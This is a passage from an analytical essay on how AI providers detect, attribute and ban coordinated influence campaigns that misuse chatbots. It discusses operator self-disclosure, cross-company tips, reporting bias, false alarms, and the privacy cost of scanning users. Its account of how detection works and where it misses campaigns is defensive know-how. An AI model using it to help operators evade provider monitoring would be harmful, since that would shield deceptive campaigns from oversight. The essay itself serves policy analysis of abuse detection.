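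Operators also reveal who they are in their conversations. The Iranian officials reached Claude through VPNs and registered with foreign phone numbers, but Anthropic found that they repeatedly named their institutions and roles. The user of one of the Chinese accounts told ChatGPT that they ran a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments. Such an admission is much stronger evidence than a Chinese-language prompt sent through a VPN, because ordinary people in China also need a VPN to use ChatGPT.

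A third route starts from published posts, which a provider can compare with its model's answers to find the account that requested them. The Burke Institute case began when OpenAI investigated AI-generated posts on social media. In the French case, Anthropic saw signs of coordination when the agency's sites published almost identical articles within three minutes, and shared hosting connected the sites to one operator.

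Links of this kind vary in strength. An X account from the tariff campaign had posted images that also appeared in an earlier Chinese operation, but OpenAI considers this insufficient to establish a connection. It gives more weight to a set of X accounts that were all opened in late 2025, had few or no followers, and quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours.

OpenAI's June and August reports and Anthropic's February post don't mention a combined p-value or give a false-alarm rate. Anthropic says it has built tools to identify coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts, but doesn't describe the statistics. Its September description of its defences against copying mentions metadata and classifiers, but also gives no false-alarm rate. The companies may run a threshold scan, a better test or no population test at all. Disclosing which could help operators avoid detection,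 so the companies' silence isn't evidence for any of these possibilities.

### Campaigns that never reach a report

The public learns of a case only if the company finds it and then chooses to publish it. Anthropic states that its cases are the most notable and novel activity it has identified, not typical misuse. The five single-account operations therefore don't show that most operators use one account. For example, if one-account and 50-account operations were equally common, and a provider found half of the one-account operations but only a twentieth of the 50-account ones, ten out of every eleven operations it found would use one account.

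The reports also overrepresent careless operators, because someone who uploads a strategy document or names an employer is much easier to catch than someone who only asks for twenty short comments a week. If a provider finds campaigns mainly through shared payment details, such sharing will look more common in its reports than it is among all campaigns.

Outside tips partly avoid this bias, because they don't depend on the provider's own detectors. Two of Anthropic's nine cases began with such tips. Researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, pointed Anthropic to the radio operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI passed on a tip that led to the Kenyan one. A provider could use such cases to measure a scan's power by rerunning the scan on data from the weeks when the operation was active. But each of these two operations used a single Claude account,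 so a provider can't use them to test a method meant for campaigns spread over many accounts.

Tips between companies also show that one provider may see only part of a campaign. If an operator divides 50 accounts evenly between two companies, each sees only 25. The Kenyan tip concerned a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links an actor that OpenAI had banned the year before to an operation that Anthropic had exposed. OpenAI's evidence on Dark Clark points to Politology, the Russian organisation that Anthropic linked to the radio operation.

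In principle, the overlap between the campaigns two companies find could be used to estimate the total number, including those both miss. If one company finds 20 campaigns, the other finds 15, and five are on both lists, the standard estimate of the total is 20 × 15 / 5, or 60. This assumes that the companies search independently and that every campaign is equally easy to find. Companies that share tips are not searching independently. If shared tips raise the overlap to ten, the estimate drops to 30, even though the actual number of campaigns is the same.

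The reports also omit wrongful bans. A company has little reason to publish a case in which 50 suspicious accounts turned out to belong to a school, and without such cases nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate from the reports.

### What a reviewer has to establish before a ban

Since many alarms will be false, a reviewer should begin with the innocent explanations. The evidence for common control should be different from the evidence that raised the alarm. If a scan flags 50 accounts for writing similar comments on energy prices, that similarity can't confirm that one actor runs the accounts. A shared payment card might confirm it, unless a school or an employer is paying for the accounts.

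Controlling many accounts isn't an offence in itself, since a company may do so openly. The reviewer has to find deception, such as invented voters or a hidden sponsor, and then decide for each account whether its user took part.

Even when an account certainly sent the campaign's requests, its owner may be a victim. Anthropic reports that proxy services often use credentials stolen from legitimate companies and individuals. Disabling the stolen credentials and warning their owner stops the misuse without punishing the wrong person.

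Some published bans are easier to justify than a ban for coordination would be. OpenAI does not allow access from China or Russia, so once it had established that the operators were in one of those countries, it could ban them whether or not they were running a campaign. These cases provide little evidence of how accurately a reviewer can judge domestic users, whose location is not grounds for a ban and whose legitimate political speech would be silenced by a mistake.

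In the Burke Institute case, the accounts' own conduct was enough for a ban, even though OpenAI says it can't determine how the institute, its representatives in Israel and the operators in Russia are related. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the institute maintains it is a legitimate think tank and argues that other people's use of its work does not prove coordination. A professor on the institute's list of experts told Quiroz-Gutierrez they had no association with it. That supports OpenAI's description of the institute's website but doesn't establish who controls the site.

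### The privacy cost

Pooling evidence means processing every user's data to find the few who are misusing the model. An analyst can run the scan itself on a list of p-values with no names or text attached. But a classifier has to process everyone's requests to compute those p-values, and the provider has to compare devices, addresses and payments to link accounts. Human review is the most intrusive step. In the energy-price example, a reviewer who opened all 128 suspicious accounts would read the conversations of about 98 ordinary people.

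A relay exposes the data of people who never signed up with the provider. Anthropic found surveillance data about one individual and working passwords from several Chinese companies among the requests that Moonshot forwarded. Xiaomi's traffic contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of its users, in at least a dozen languages. Those users had no reason to expect that investigators at an American company might read their messages.

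A provider can reduce the intrusion by working in stages. It can run the scan without identities, check for shared payments or devices only after an alarm, and open conversations only if that check suggests common control. But an operation like Dark Clark, which is detectable from its text, might never reach the last stage. The provider needs only the weekly test results to set its cut-off from past weeks, so it doesn't have to keep years of messages. If it changes the classifier, though, it needs the old messages to recompute the old results.

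Anthropic can require identity verification when it detects signs of resale or of access from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that fail. This is milder than an immediate ban and makes it harder for an operator to get new accounts. However, Persian prompts about politics, a VPN and a foreign phone number are as consistent with an Iranian dissident as with an Iranian propaganda office, and the dissident may risk more by submitting an identity document.

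Both companies also pass their findings to other companies and to authorities. A user matched by mistake could then lose accounts elsewhere or come to a government's attention, and lifting the original ban would not undo that. The provider should therefore complete its review before it shares a user's details, even if it has already suspended the account.
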